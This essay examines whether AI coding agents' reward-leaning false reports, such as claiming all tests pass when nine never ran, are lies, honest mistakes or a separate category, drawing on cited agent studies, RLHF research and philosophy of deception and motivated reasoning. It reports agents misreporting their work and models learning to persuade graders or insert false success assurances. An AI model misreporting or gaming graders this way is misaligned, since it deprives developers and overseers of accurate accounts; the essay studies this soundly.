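# Whether reward-correlated error in AI models differs from honest mistakes

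## Lies, honest mistakes and errors that lean toward reward

People usually sort false statements into lies, which the speaker knows to be false, and honest mistakes, which the speaker believes. Some false statements that AI models make, about the world or about their own work, are hard to classify this way. The model shows no sign of having registered that the statement is false, yet its errors repeatedly favor what its training rewarded. Some writers treat such errors as a third category. Others hold that they are ordinary errors with a particular training history, and that giving them a separate name explains nothing.

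One example illustrates most of the dispute. A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on the developer's behalf, to fix a bug and run the project's forty tests. A database fails to start, so nine of the tests never run, but the agent reports "all tests pass." That is a misreport, a false or misleading statement by a model about the world or its own work. It would mislead even if the nine tests would have passed, because the developer now thinks they ran.

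Agents do produce misreports like this one, but how often depends heavily on how broadly misreporting is defined. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with their command logs in 18 runs for each of fourteen set-ups. One count pooled three faults: claiming that tests pass without having run any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files and then reporting almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI committed one of these in five runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most set-ups never did. The figure is much higher in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which checked 435 reports from real sessions against the work records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

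Counts like these leave open why an agent wrote what it wrote. For the report on the forty tests there are four candidate explanations:

- The agent lied. The log listed nine tests as not run, and the model registered this. Information that the statement was false existed inside the model, in a form the model could use, when it wrote the report. Such information is represented falsity, and a lie is a misreport made with it.
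- The agent made an unsupported claim. It started the tests in the background, never opened the output, and registered that it did not know the result. It then wrote the answer that had earned high scores in training.
- The agent had a reward-shaped belief. The log ended with "31 passed" and mentioned the nine missing tests only far above. The model took this for a clean run and believed it, because training had rewarded favourable readings of unclear logs.
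- The agent made an honest mistake. It misread the same log by chance, and the direction of the slip owed nothing to what training had rewarded.

A reward-correlated error is a false report that the model does not represent as false and that errs in the direction training rewarded. It takes two forms, the unsupported claim and the reward-shaped belief.

Some of these explanations are harder to tell apart than others. To separate a lie from the rest, an investigator has to decide when a model counts as believing something. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) needed a rule for this in *Telling FIBS* because they were training detectors to find lies in a model's internal activity. They define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false, and they accept any of three grounds for ascribing the belief. The model's context may contain clear evidence, such as a tool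 result. The model may give the opposite answer when the experimenters remove a pressure or incentive and change as little else as possible. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training.

Under the rule about clear evidence, the coding agent's report counts as a knowing falsehood if the log plainly lists nine tests as not run. This is practical for labelling a large dataset, but it treats everything in the log as something the model took in, so an agent that skimmed past the line would count as a liar. Removing the incentive gives better information, but an agent with a slanted way of reading might read the log correctly once success is no longer rewarded, and it would then be wrongly classed as having known the truth all along.

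*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, used a rubric that draws a different distinction, between claims with no basis and claims with a bad one. When an agent claims that tests pass, the judge searches the session for a test run, and if there is none, the claim is unsupported by definition. Inventing a result can be rated "severe" but misreading a log that looks like a pass cannot, on the reasoning that a mistake requires something to misread, such as an exit code or a partial output.

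Reward-shaped beliefs and honest mistakes are the hardest pair to separate, because they can leave identical records. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, a command filtered the output of a code checker called Biome, leaving the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside complaints. The session record is consistent with either a trained habit of taking such lines as good news or a single slip. Existing rubrics mostly do not try to decide between the two. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts an answer that rests on a misreading or miscalculation as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, notes that hidden tests can establish the final state of the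 code but cannot on their own show that the agent knew of a defect.

### How training selects reports

Reinforcement learning trains a model to be more likely to produce outputs like those a grader scored highly. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. For example, a coding agent attempts a task many times, each attempt ends in some code and a report, and the grader scores what it can see.

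The grader scores an agent's outputs and has no access to its beliefs. If the agent reports "all tests pass" and the grader does not rerun the tests, the agent gets the same score whether it lied, guessed, read the log with a bias toward passing, or made an honest mistake. Training then strengthens whatever processing led to the report.

Training on reward could turn random errors into errors that lean toward reward. Suppose that an agent, early in training, misreads unclear logs equally often in both directions. When it mistakes a successful run for a failure, it wastes steps on a bug that does not exist and reports a problem. When it mistakes a partial run for a successful one, it reports success and the grader gives it a high score. After enough rounds, the favourable misreading becomes more common than the other, even if the model never detects that any of its reports are false. This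 outcome is not guaranteed, since the same scores could equally well teach an agent to lie.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence that graders can reward work for looking correct. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward stands in for human approval. The researchers compared this imperfect reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every unit test. Under the perfect reward, correctness improved while human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which people accepted wrong work grew much less than under the imperfect reward. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. Approval rates cannot show whether the imperfect reward also changed what the model believed.

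Yang and colleagues point to a case closer to the test report. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what software tools will return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. These raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. But in other tests they cite, a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. How much training favours a false report that looks good therefore depends on what the grader checks.

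### Two readings of "reward-correlated"

"Reward-correlated" can have a weaker, statistical meaning or a stronger, causal one. In the statistical sense, a model's errors lean toward what training rewarded. For example, eighty of a hundred misreports about test runs might overstate success. In the causal sense, the errors would have leaned the other way if the reward had been reversed. If the causal claim is right, a second copy of the agent, whose graders gave high scores for finding failures, should tend to find failures that are not there in the same unclear logs.

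The causal reading is a stronger claim because errors can lean toward success without the reward causing it. If most unclear logs come from incomplete runs, most misreadings can only be too favourable, and careless reading alone may produce eighty favourable errors in a hundred. Models may also pick up the lean from human writing before reinforcement learning starts, since developers' messages may announce passing tests more often than failing ones. An agent that wrongly sees a failure also has a reason to look again and may correct itself, but one that wrongly sees success stops working. This difference alone could leave mostly favourable errors in the final reports, even if the agent's first readings were evenly split. Yang and colleagues similarly observe that a mistaken assertion of a clean check can end validation too early.

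Reversing the reward is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of a situation to see whether the behaviour changes. If the second copy also errs toward success eighty times in a hundred, the reward did not cause the lean. If it does so only twenty times, the reward set the direction. If it does so sixty times, neither explanation would be complete, because the reward would have contributed to a lean that something else had started.

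Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, ran an experiment of this kind on a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one run they rewarded it for recommending safe options over risky ones, and in another for the opposite. They did the same with immediate and delayed payoffs. They then gave each model written principles that favoured the option its training had not rewarded. The more training the models had, the more often all four recommended the rewarded option anyway, and their written reasoning twisted the principles to support it. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a psychological term for reasoning toward a desired conclusion by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest. The reasoning favoured whichever option training had rewarded, as the causal reading requires. But the models were recommending choices, and the result does not establish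 that any of them came to hold a false belief.

Only a collection of errors can lean toward reward in the statistical sense. A single favourable misreading of a log could be chance, just as a single heads could come from a fair coin. Calling the agent's "all tests pass" a reward-shaped belief is a claim about what caused that particular report. A tally of other reports can make the claim more or less likely, but can't prove it.

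### The separate-category view and the ordinary-error view

The separate-category view holds that reward-correlated error is neither a lie nor an honest mistake. The best argument for this view is that the distinction helps predict an agent's future errors. Chance misreadings go in both directions and partly cancel over many reports, whereas reward-shaped misreadings lean toward whatever earned reward, probably most where the grader was least able to check. A developer who allows only for ordinary clumsiness will therefore allow for too little error. On this view the agent also isn't knowingly saying something false, so asking it to be honest, or searching its internal activity for a registered falsehood, may turn up nothing. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, attributes agents' overselling of their work to "subconscious"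 drives, motivated reasoning and confabulation more than to deliberate lying. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between false statements that follow a wrong belief and statements made with little regard to belief, and proposes a Bullshit Index to measure the second tendency.

Defenders of the ordinary-error view can accept all of these facts and still deny that they add up to a new kind of error. Training shapes all of a model's beliefs, including the true ones. For example, an agent may read logs correctly because training rewarded correct readings. Statisticians have long separated bias, which is error in one direction, from random noise, and a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too low is not halfway between lying and honesty. Once an investigator knows what the model registered, how accurate its readings are and which way they lean,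 calling the error a new kind adds no further fact. Defenders can also object that the proposed category joins two unlike things. An agent that registers its own ignorance and announces success anyway has withheld something the developer needed, while an agent that misread the log has withheld nothing. On this view, the unsupported claim belongs with dishonesty and the reward-shaped belief with mistakes, which leaves no cases for a third category.

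The two sides can easily talk past each other, because the dispute contains three questions and an answer to one leaves the others open.

Errors that lean toward reward form a coherent category only if there is a real difference between the false beliefs a model holds because training rewarded them and its other false beliefs, which training also helped produce.

This category may be empty even though it is coherent. Every apparent instance might turn out to be a lie whose evidence nobody found, or a chance misreading that looked slanted only because people remember the favourable ones. Finding out whether real cases exist requires evidence about what models register and about what happens to their errors when the reward changes.

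Even if some errors do lean toward reward, a separate name for them is of little use if an engineer who knew only the rate and direction of the errors would make the same predictions and repairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed tasks. That improvement could come from fewer lies, fewer guesses or more careful reading of logs. If one change in grading would bring about all three, the separate name adds little. But if agents that have been trained to stop lying still misread logs in the direction that earns reward, developers need to know which problem they have.

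## Conceptual arguments for and against a separate category

People also make errors that happen to suit them, and writers argued about how to classify those errors before anyone raised the question about coding agents. Much of that argument also applies to trained models, and some of it applies better to models than to people.

### Errors that serve a purpose

The essayist Zack Davis starts with the example of someone who adds 143 and 28, forgets to carry the one, and gets 161 instead of 171. The wrong answer doesn't benefit this person, who will fix it as soon as somebody points it out. Tiredness may make such slips more frequent, but it doesn't bias them in the person's favor. An observer therefore can't predict the wrong answer from what the person wants, or infer what the person wants from the wrong answer.

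Davis contrasts this with a father who resolves to talk calmly with his teenage son, then "loses control" and makes threats. The father did not plan the outburst, but he tends to lose control when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, and threats are a way of getting it. In another of Davis's cases, which is closer to the misread test log, a friend asks an inexperienced baker, "Why did you just add an eighth-cup of vanilla?" The baker hears "Did you", answers "Yes", and so avoids a question that would have exposed their inexperience. Davis allows that slow hearing might explain the mistake, but finds the mistake suspiciously convenient.

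Davis proposes treating intent as the cause of any behaviour that reliably steers toward some outcome, whether or not anyone consciously aims at it. Davis calls this "algorithmic intent" and would likewise call it algorithmic deception when signals persist because they make receivers' beliefs less accurate. For instance, Photuris fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Davis would call this deception without any qualifying prefix, even though a firefly has no thoughts about misleading anyone. In another example, which resembles reinforcement learning, a company filters a language model's advertising copy for the version that sells best, and the winning version makes a false medical claim. No one at the company intended to deceive, but Davis hopes that a court would reject this as a defence.

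Under this argument, motivated errors differ from other errors in two ways. An observer can predict them from what the agent stands to gain, and they resist correction. The first feature applies well to AI models, because someone who knows what training rewarded can predict the direction of a reward-shaped belief but not of an honest mistake.

Resistance to correction is a poor way to tell reward-correlated errors from honest mistakes in AI models. An agent may admit its mistake as soon as a developer points to the nine missing tests, then misread the next log in the same way, because the conversation did not change the model. Errors that serve no purpose also persist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer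 is 1. Part of the difficulty is that models receive text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. The error is persistent and always an overcount, but it is closer to an honest mistake, since probably no grader rewarded extra Ds.

One reader objected that Davis's proposal finds intent almost everywhere. Natural selection favoured pale skin in some populations because it lets in more sunlight, which the body needs to make vitamin D. On Davis's account, the reader complained, a pale person "intends" to get more vitamin D, even without knowing what vitamin D is. The reader also asked whether it would still count as our intention if the atmosphere changed and our distant descendants evolved a different skin colour.

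Another reader replied with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as pursuing a goal. The stance is worth taking only when it gives a much shorter description of the system's behaviour than an account of how the system is built. It is clearly worth treating a chess program as trying to win, since the alternative is to trace millions of calculations. Pale skin does not meet this condition, because the supposed goal predicts nothing about a particular person that a description of the skin does not.

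This reply answers the objection to Davis's concept, but it also narrows the category when applied to models. Suppose training gave an agent one fixed habit of treating the last line of a log as the whole result. A plain description of the habit predicts every misreading, including those that make a successful run look like a failure. A drive toward success would add nothing to the explanation, so this is a vitamin D case, even though reward produced the habit. Now suppose a second agent trusts the last line when it is favourable, searches further up when it is not, and takes a missing log as a sign that nothing went wrong. No simple rule about reading logs covers all of this behaviour, but "it concludes whatever lets it report success" does. Davis's argument supports a separate category only for errors this flexible. Reinforcement learning could produce either agent, and a count of favourable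 misreadings might not distinguish them.

Other readers worried that people who hear "intent" will tend to think of conscious intent, however the writer defines it. They also worried that, because most talk of intent is about humans, a definition that also fits fireflies and language models could make that talk less clear.

### Deception and misbelief defined by function

Philosophers of biology have made the same idea more exact. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, start from the requirement that a definition of deception must distinguish it from mere error. Definitions of human deception usually do this by requiring an intention to mislead, but that requirement excludes deception by animals such as fireflies. Biologists have mostly looked instead at who benefits and who is harmed. On an influential account by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation,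 systematically benefits the sender and systematically harms the receiver.

"Misinformation" has a precise meaning here. The information that a message m carries about a state of the world q is

log₂( P(q given m) / P(q) ),

which measures how far the message raises or lowers the probability of q. A message carries misinformation if it makes a false state more probable or the true state less probable. Suppose that a developer thinks it 60% likely that the full test suite ran and passed, and that the report "all tests pass" raises this to 90%. The report then carries log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 0.6 bits, in favour of a full pass. If nine tests never ran, those bits are misinformation. The figure is the same whether the agent lied, guessed or misread the log by chance, so misinformation alone can't separate deception from error.

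Artiga and Paternotte also don't think that deception should be defined by its costs and benefits. A white lie can help the person who hears it, and some people will tell one even at a small cost to themselves. Artiga and Paternotte found no confirmed cases of this kind among animals and had to invent examples, but they argue that a definition of deception should not exclude such cases in advance.

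Their own definition relies on function, meaning the effect that explains why a trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On this definition, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep information from them, and it succeeds. When a capuchin monkey wrongly believes that a predator is near and gives an alarm call, it misinforms the group. But alarm calls exist because they have often enough carried true information about predators, so this call is an error. Some capuchins also give alarm calls when no predator is around, which distracts dominant monkeys and gives the caller access to food. The two kinds of call differ in what explains them, and a recording of one call might not reveal which kind it is.

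*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the functional approach to people. On this account, a person deceives if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, even if they don't intend this or aren't aware of it, and the victim's false belief is then neither an accident nor a mere mistake. The nature of self-deception is similarly disputed. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) notes that some theorists regard it as a simple error of self-knowledge, and finds the existing theories problematic. Functional theories also face objections, including that some versions count perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive. *Deception as Mimicry* refines the theory to deal with several other objections.

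Apart from the work on self-deception, these accounts are about misleading others, whereas a reward-shaped belief is a false belief that the model itself holds. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) separate false beliefs that come from a breakdown in the believer from those that arise when the believer is working normally. Their example is a computer program that solves physics problems with Newton's laws. If a glitch makes it miscalculate the fall of an apple, the program has broken down. If someone asks about an apple travelling near the speed of light, the program runs normally but still gives a wrong answer, because Newton's laws do not hold at that speed.

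Living things have no designer who could say what "working normally" means, so McKay and Dennett follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan in defining it by evolutionary history. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is working normally in this sense, because it is doing what immune systems did to keep their owners alive before transplants existed.

Some false beliefs that a normally working system produces are only tolerated by-products. Manufacturers bias smoke detectors toward false alarms because a missed fire does far more harm than a needless evacuation, but buyers would prefer a detector that caught every fire without false alarms. McKay and Dennett were looking for false beliefs that were themselves useful to the believer and that evolution favoured for that reason. After considering delusions, religious belief and self-deception, they accept only "positive illusions", such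 as some patients' unrealistic confidence about their recovery.

Some of their critics thought even that claim went too far. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs* (2009) that misbeliefs people pick up from one another also tend to result from limitations of the mechanisms involved, and that few if any are adaptations. McKay and Dennett report in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009) that some other commentators considered the evidence for useful misbelief obvious and widespread.

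### Whether training gives an error a function

A function of this kind requires a history of selection. If a sudden mutation made many animals misuse a signal at once, Artiga and Paternotte would class the misuse as something like a collective error, because its effects do not explain why it spread. But they adopt the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that recent selection is enough.

Reinforcement learning seems to meet this condition, since it strengthens whatever processing led to high scores. It is harder to determine which effect of a favourable misreading produced the score.

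Suppose an agent reports on 100 unclear logs, 80 from clean runs and 20 from partial ones. The grader gives one point for each report of success and never reruns the tests. An agent that reads every log accurately earns 80 points, while one that reads every log as a clean run earns 100. Both earn 80 points on the clean runs, so the second agent's entire advantage comes from its 20 false reports of success. Training favours the second agent because of that advantage. On Artiga and Paternotte's definition, its habit of reading unclear logs as clean runs would then have the function of misinforming.

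If the grader instead reruns the tests and gives a point for each true report, the accurate agent scores 100 and the favourable reader scores 80. An agent that still misreads a few partial runs after this training resembles the capuchin that mistakenly believes a predator is near. Its reports misinform, but that is not why the habit survived training.

The first grader's case also differs from the smoke detector's, where a perfect detector is better than a biased one. As long as this grader does not check, a biased log reader earns more reward than a perfect one. McKay and Dennett expect such situations to be uncommon in nature, since acting on false beliefs usually harms an animal eventually. With a grader that never reruns the tests, a model avoids that harm. The functional argument for a separate category therefore looks stronger for trained models than for people, at least where graders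 really do skip this check.

An error that correlates with reward does not show that the model has a false belief. McKay and Dennett point out that people look both ways before crossing a road that they are almost sure is empty. They are following a cautious policy, not acting on a belief that a car is coming, and the policy protects them as well as the false belief would. Training could likewise teach an agent to report success when in doubt, without changing how it reads logs. The result would be an unsupported claim that earns the same score and serves the same function as a reward-shaped belief.

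The word "error" also raises a difficulty. Even in their best cases, McKay and Dennett do not think a belief is useful because it is false. A patient's confidence may aid recovery whether or not it is justified, and McKay and Dennett would expect evolution to produce a tendency toward certain ungrounded beliefs, some of which turn out to be true. Similarly, the favourable log reader reports success on the eighty clean runs for the same reason as on the twenty partial ones. A defender of the ordinary-error view can reasonably conclude that if training has created a distinct kind of thing here, it is a way of forming beliefs, and the errors are the cases where it produces false ones.

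### The dispute over the word "lie"

Another argument concerns what counts as lying. It began when the writer Jessica Taylor used a broad notion of lying in an essay about predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people should reserve "lie" for statements the speaker knows are false.

Alexander distinguishes intentional deception, unintentional deception and complete honesty, but English has only two short labels for them, "lie" and "not a lie". He groups unintentional deception with honesty, mainly because he thinks most people already use the words this way and that departing from common usage invites confusion and abuse. He reads Taylor as grouping it with intentional deception, and says he doesn't fully understand why. Taylor's explanation is that intentions can be subconscious, so lies can be too, but that a lie requires some aim behind the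 behavior. By her standard, a forgotten carry in arithmetic would still be an honest mistake.

Alexander also objects that if "lying" is defined broadly enough to cover nearly every false statement, the word conveys almost no information. Alexander adds that a person who would listen to the suggestion that they might be biased will become angry and defensive if someone calls them a liar.

Davis accepts that a word must exclude something, but rejects the point about anger. Davis argues that if a man called Elijah says things that mislead the people who trust him, and he could reasonably have avoided it, his behaviour is deceptive however he reacts to being told so. Bad social consequences may be a reason to keep quiet about Elijah, but Davis does not accept them as a reason to define the category so that it excludes him. Davis adds that motivated error, unlike simple mistakes, responds to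 incentives, including the prospect of blame, so treating it as innocent removes one pressure that might reduce it.

Davis also suspects that the ordinary concept of lying rests on a mistaken assumption that most people who mislead others know they are doing it. As evidence, Davis cites an old essay by Alexander about a Republican who claimed that his opponent voted with President Obama's economic policies 97 percent of the time. The figure covered votes of every kind, and Alexander called the claim a lie. Davis asks how Alexander could have known, since the politician or someone on his staff might have misread the statistic in a convenient way and never gone back to check.

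Alexander replies that consequences are irrelevant to questions of fact but not to the choice of a definition. Reality limits how people can sensibly use a word but doesn't settle every detail, so something else has to settle the rest. He compares this to designing a programming language. If users will keep forgetting to put a required semicolon at the end of every line and crashing their programs, that is a good reason to drop the requirement. Davis later acknowledged needing to explain why this appeal to consequences is legitimate and the one about Elijah's anger is not.

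Alexander seems right that people may choose definitions partly for their effects, but this has limited bearing on models. Alexander, Taylor and Davis all accept that unintentional deception exists and differs from knowing falsehood. They disagree about which of two words to use for it. A developer describing a coding agent can use a third term, "reward-correlated error", which has no everyday meaning to protect. Alexander does give the ordinary-error view some support by pointing out that English already has the word "bias" for the state between honest mistakes and knowing falsehood.

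One participant in the dispute tried to draw the line using three cases in which somebody promises to arrive in ten minutes and takes twenty. The first person would have said "twenty" immediately if a friend had asked privately with nothing at stake, and the participant counts this as a lie. The second would still have said "ten", but on going over the estimate would have noticed likely delays that they had preferred not to think about. The third made a careful estimate and had bad luck. The participant does not count the second or third case as lying. For a coding agent's error, the corresponding explanations would be a lie, a reward-shaped belief and an honest mistake.

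None of these cases covers a person who has no idea how long the journey will take and says "ten minutes" because it sounds good. This unsupported claim may not belong with the innocent cases. American fraud law often treats such claims severely. According to the US Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, reckless indifference to whether a claim is true is enough to show fraudulent intent. The comparison gives some support to the objection that the category of reward-correlated error combines two unlike things.

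### Whether the label covers every error

Alexander's complaint about words that apply to everything leads to the best argument for the ordinary-error view. Training shapes all of a model's statements, true and false, so reward helps cause every error the model makes. If that is enough to make an error "reward-correlated", the label applies to every error and can't distinguish one kind from another.

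Kalai and colleagues give this argument some mathematical support. Many tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never optimal, whatever one's beliefs about the correct answer.

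Their example is the birthday of the paper's first author. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under this grading, a random date is a better bet than no answer, because it has about one chance in 365 of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to reward models, which are trained models that stand in for human graders. If a reward model scores confident, detailed answers higher than accurate ones, training will push toward detailed fabrication. So even an invented birthday can fit what training rewarded, though few people would call it deceptive.

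Some errors arise before there is any grader, so reward cannot explain every error. Before reinforcement learning, developers train a model to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof relates writing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can write statements can also be used to judge them, by accepting those to which it assigns a high enough probability. They show that a model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging them.

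Models can't reliably judge facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. This result doesn't depend on reward. In later training, reward removes some errors that the model learned from its text, such as common misconceptions.

The argument also conflates guessing with leaning toward good news, both of which a grader can encourage. Suppose that the coding agent never opened the test output and thinks it 30% likely that all forty tests ran and passed. If the grader reruns the tests and scores the report as right or wrong, "all tests pass" earns 0.3 points on average, "not all tests passed" earns 0.7, and "I did not check" earns nothing. This grading encourages a pessimistic guess. If the grader instead gives a point for any report of success without rerunning the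 tests, "all tests pass" earns a full point whatever the agent thinks.

Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain why models make claims they have no basis for, but not why those claims would make the model's own work look good. That bias requires a grader that rewards good news more than bad. Unlike a student in an exam, a coding agent can also open the output and find out the answer. If the grader reruns the tests, checking first and then reporting the truth earns the full point, so guessing only makes sense if checking has some downside.

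### Errors that would change direction with the reward

Defenders of a separate category can reply that "reward-correlated" should be read causally, so that the category includes only errors whose direction would flip if the reward did. An error would not qualify just because reward played some part in its history. Similarly, every fire needs oxygen, but investigators still distinguish arson from faulty wiring because they want to know what made the difference.

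The rule excludes many errors, including a model's wrong letter count for "DEEPSEEK". Rewarding the model for counting fewer letters might change its answer, but there is no reason to think a reward for counting more caused the error. The rule also excludes birthdays that a model gets wrong before reinforcement learning.

A birthday that a model invents after reinforcement learning is a mixed case, as a change in the grading makes clear. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

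p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points and an even guess loses 4 points on average. A model that training had fitted to this grading would stop offering dates that it did not know.

The new grading would change whether the model answers. It wouldn't favor one wrong date over another, so reward may explain why the model named a date but not why it named the 15th of June. Anyone who applies the flip rule has to state which feature of the error should flip. "All tests pass" fits the category better than the birthday does, because a grader that rewards good news could affect both whether the agent makes a claim and what it claims.

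"Flipping the reward" is also ambiguous. If an agent was rewarded for reporting success, flipping the reward could mean rewarding reports of failure, rewarding both reports equally, or rewarding only accuracy. Under equal rewards, the agent might stop favoring reports of success without starting to favor reports of failure. That result would suggest that the reward had maintained the bias, but anyone who required a full reversal would wrongly count it as a failure.

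Another problem is that true reports can flip too. If the grader had rewarded reports of failure, the favourable reader from the earlier example might have become an unfavourable one and called the eighty clean runs failures. The flip rule therefore picks out a habit that produces both true and false reports, as one would expect from the functional accounts. Defenders can respond by adding a condition about evidence. If someone edits a log so that nine tests clearly did not run, an accurate reader changes its report, but a reader with a strong enough lean does not. An error would then belong in the category if it follows the reward where it should have followed the log. This definition is reasonable, and it excludes both the forgotten carry and the extra Ds. However, accepting it means giving up the idea that the errors are distinctive in themselves, since the same habit also produces correct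 reports.

Defenders of the ordinary-error view can still reply with a case of two agents that have identical internal settings. One acquired its favourable reading habit because a careless grader rewarded it, and the other acquired the same habit through an improbable training accident unrelated to reward. Under the flip rule, only the first agent's errors belong in the category, and Artiga and Paternotte would presumably treat the second agent like their sudden mutation. But both agents will misread the same logs in the same way from now on, so a developer who has to work with one of them has no reason to care which it is.

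Defenders of a separate category can say that developers never have a complete description of an agent's behaviour. Developers see only some of its reports, and knowing what its graders rewarded may help them predict where else the same bias will appear. This is probably the defenders' best answer, but it changes their claim. It treats the training history as evidence about errors that developers have not yet seen, rather than as something that makes an error different in kind, and the value of that evidence depends on how well it predicts those errors.

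## What research on human bias shows about separating motive from error

Psychologists have tried for about fifty years to separate the errors people make because they want something from the errors they would have made anyway. In the best-known case, people tend to take credit for their successes and, less strongly, to deny responsibility for their failures. Early researchers assumed that people do this because they want to think well of themselves.

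In 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross challenged this explanation. A student who has passed every exam so far and then fails one can reasonably conclude that an unusually hard paper is a more plausible cause than a sudden loss of ability, without any wish to protect her pride. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes this as the most damaging criticism of the field. Critics could use people's existing beliefs and expectations to explain every study that claimed to show motivated reasoning. By 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi had concluded that the studies of the time could not settle the dispute, because theorists could explain any of them either way.

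Tetlock and Levi suggested building precise models of how people judge what caused an event, instead of treating motives and cognition as competing explanations. Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed this suggestion with a two-stage model. A motive first influences which knowledge a person draws on, and the person then uses that knowledge to pick a cause.

Kunda generalised this idea. On her account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for supporting facts and choose rules of inference that favour the conclusion, without realising that a different wish would have led them to different facts and rules. If they can't build a good enough case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

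Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers created the motive. In one, people had to say how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the athletes' final ranking. Only those who expected watching to take a lot of effort came to believe that several competitions predict the final scores better than one does, which let them conclude that a fairly small sample would be enough. The researchers had chosen at random who would expect this effort, and the effort has no bearing on statistics, so different prior beliefs can't explain the result. But Kunda concedes that the people who expected more work may have thought harder and found a useful rule.

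In another study, Kunda found that women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. A prior belief that caffeine was safe seems unlikely to explain this, because men presumably held similar beliefs and Kunda found no such difference among them. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor.

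Sherman and Kunda later found that a motive can bias people who are reading carefully. People with a reason to reject a study on caffeine rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still rated the strong parts above the weak ones. So a coding agent's sensitivity to evidence doesn't rule out a belief shaped by reward. An agent might correctly report a failure when the log clearly shows it, and still lean toward concluding that it succeeded when the log is unclear.

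### Different starting beliefs

Researchers still raise the objection from the 1970s, now in a more precise form. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard study designs often can't show that a political motive caused a bias. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review the debate and call this difficulty an "observational equivalence problem". People usually already believe what they want to be true, so explanations based on motive and on prior belief predict the same judgments.

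A small example shows how two people can judge the same evidence differently without any motive. Ana thinks it 80% likely that a certain policy reduces crime, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. Both read a study which finds that the policy works. Before reading it, both think there is an even chance that the study is sound, in which case it reports the truth, and an even chance that it is worthless, in which case its finding is a coin flip. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the study is sound, given its finding:

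P(sound given finding) = P(finding given sound) × P(sound) / P(finding).

Ana expects a sound study to find that the policy works with probability 0.8, so her probability that this study is sound is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 62%. Ben's is 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 29%. Ben has reasoned correctly from his prior belief, and he may even have hoped that the policy would work. But because he now trusts the study less than half as much as Ana does, an observer might accuse him of dismissing evidence he dislikes.

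In a famous 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more faults in the study that contradicted them. Kunda acknowledges that they may have wanted to keep their views, or that the contrary study may have seemed less plausible to them, which weakens the experiment as evidence of motive. A 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto measured people's beliefs about a policy separately from their support for it, and showed only some of them a fictitious study's results before they rated its methods. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that even this design may not fully separate the two, because people's beliefs and wishes may influence each other.

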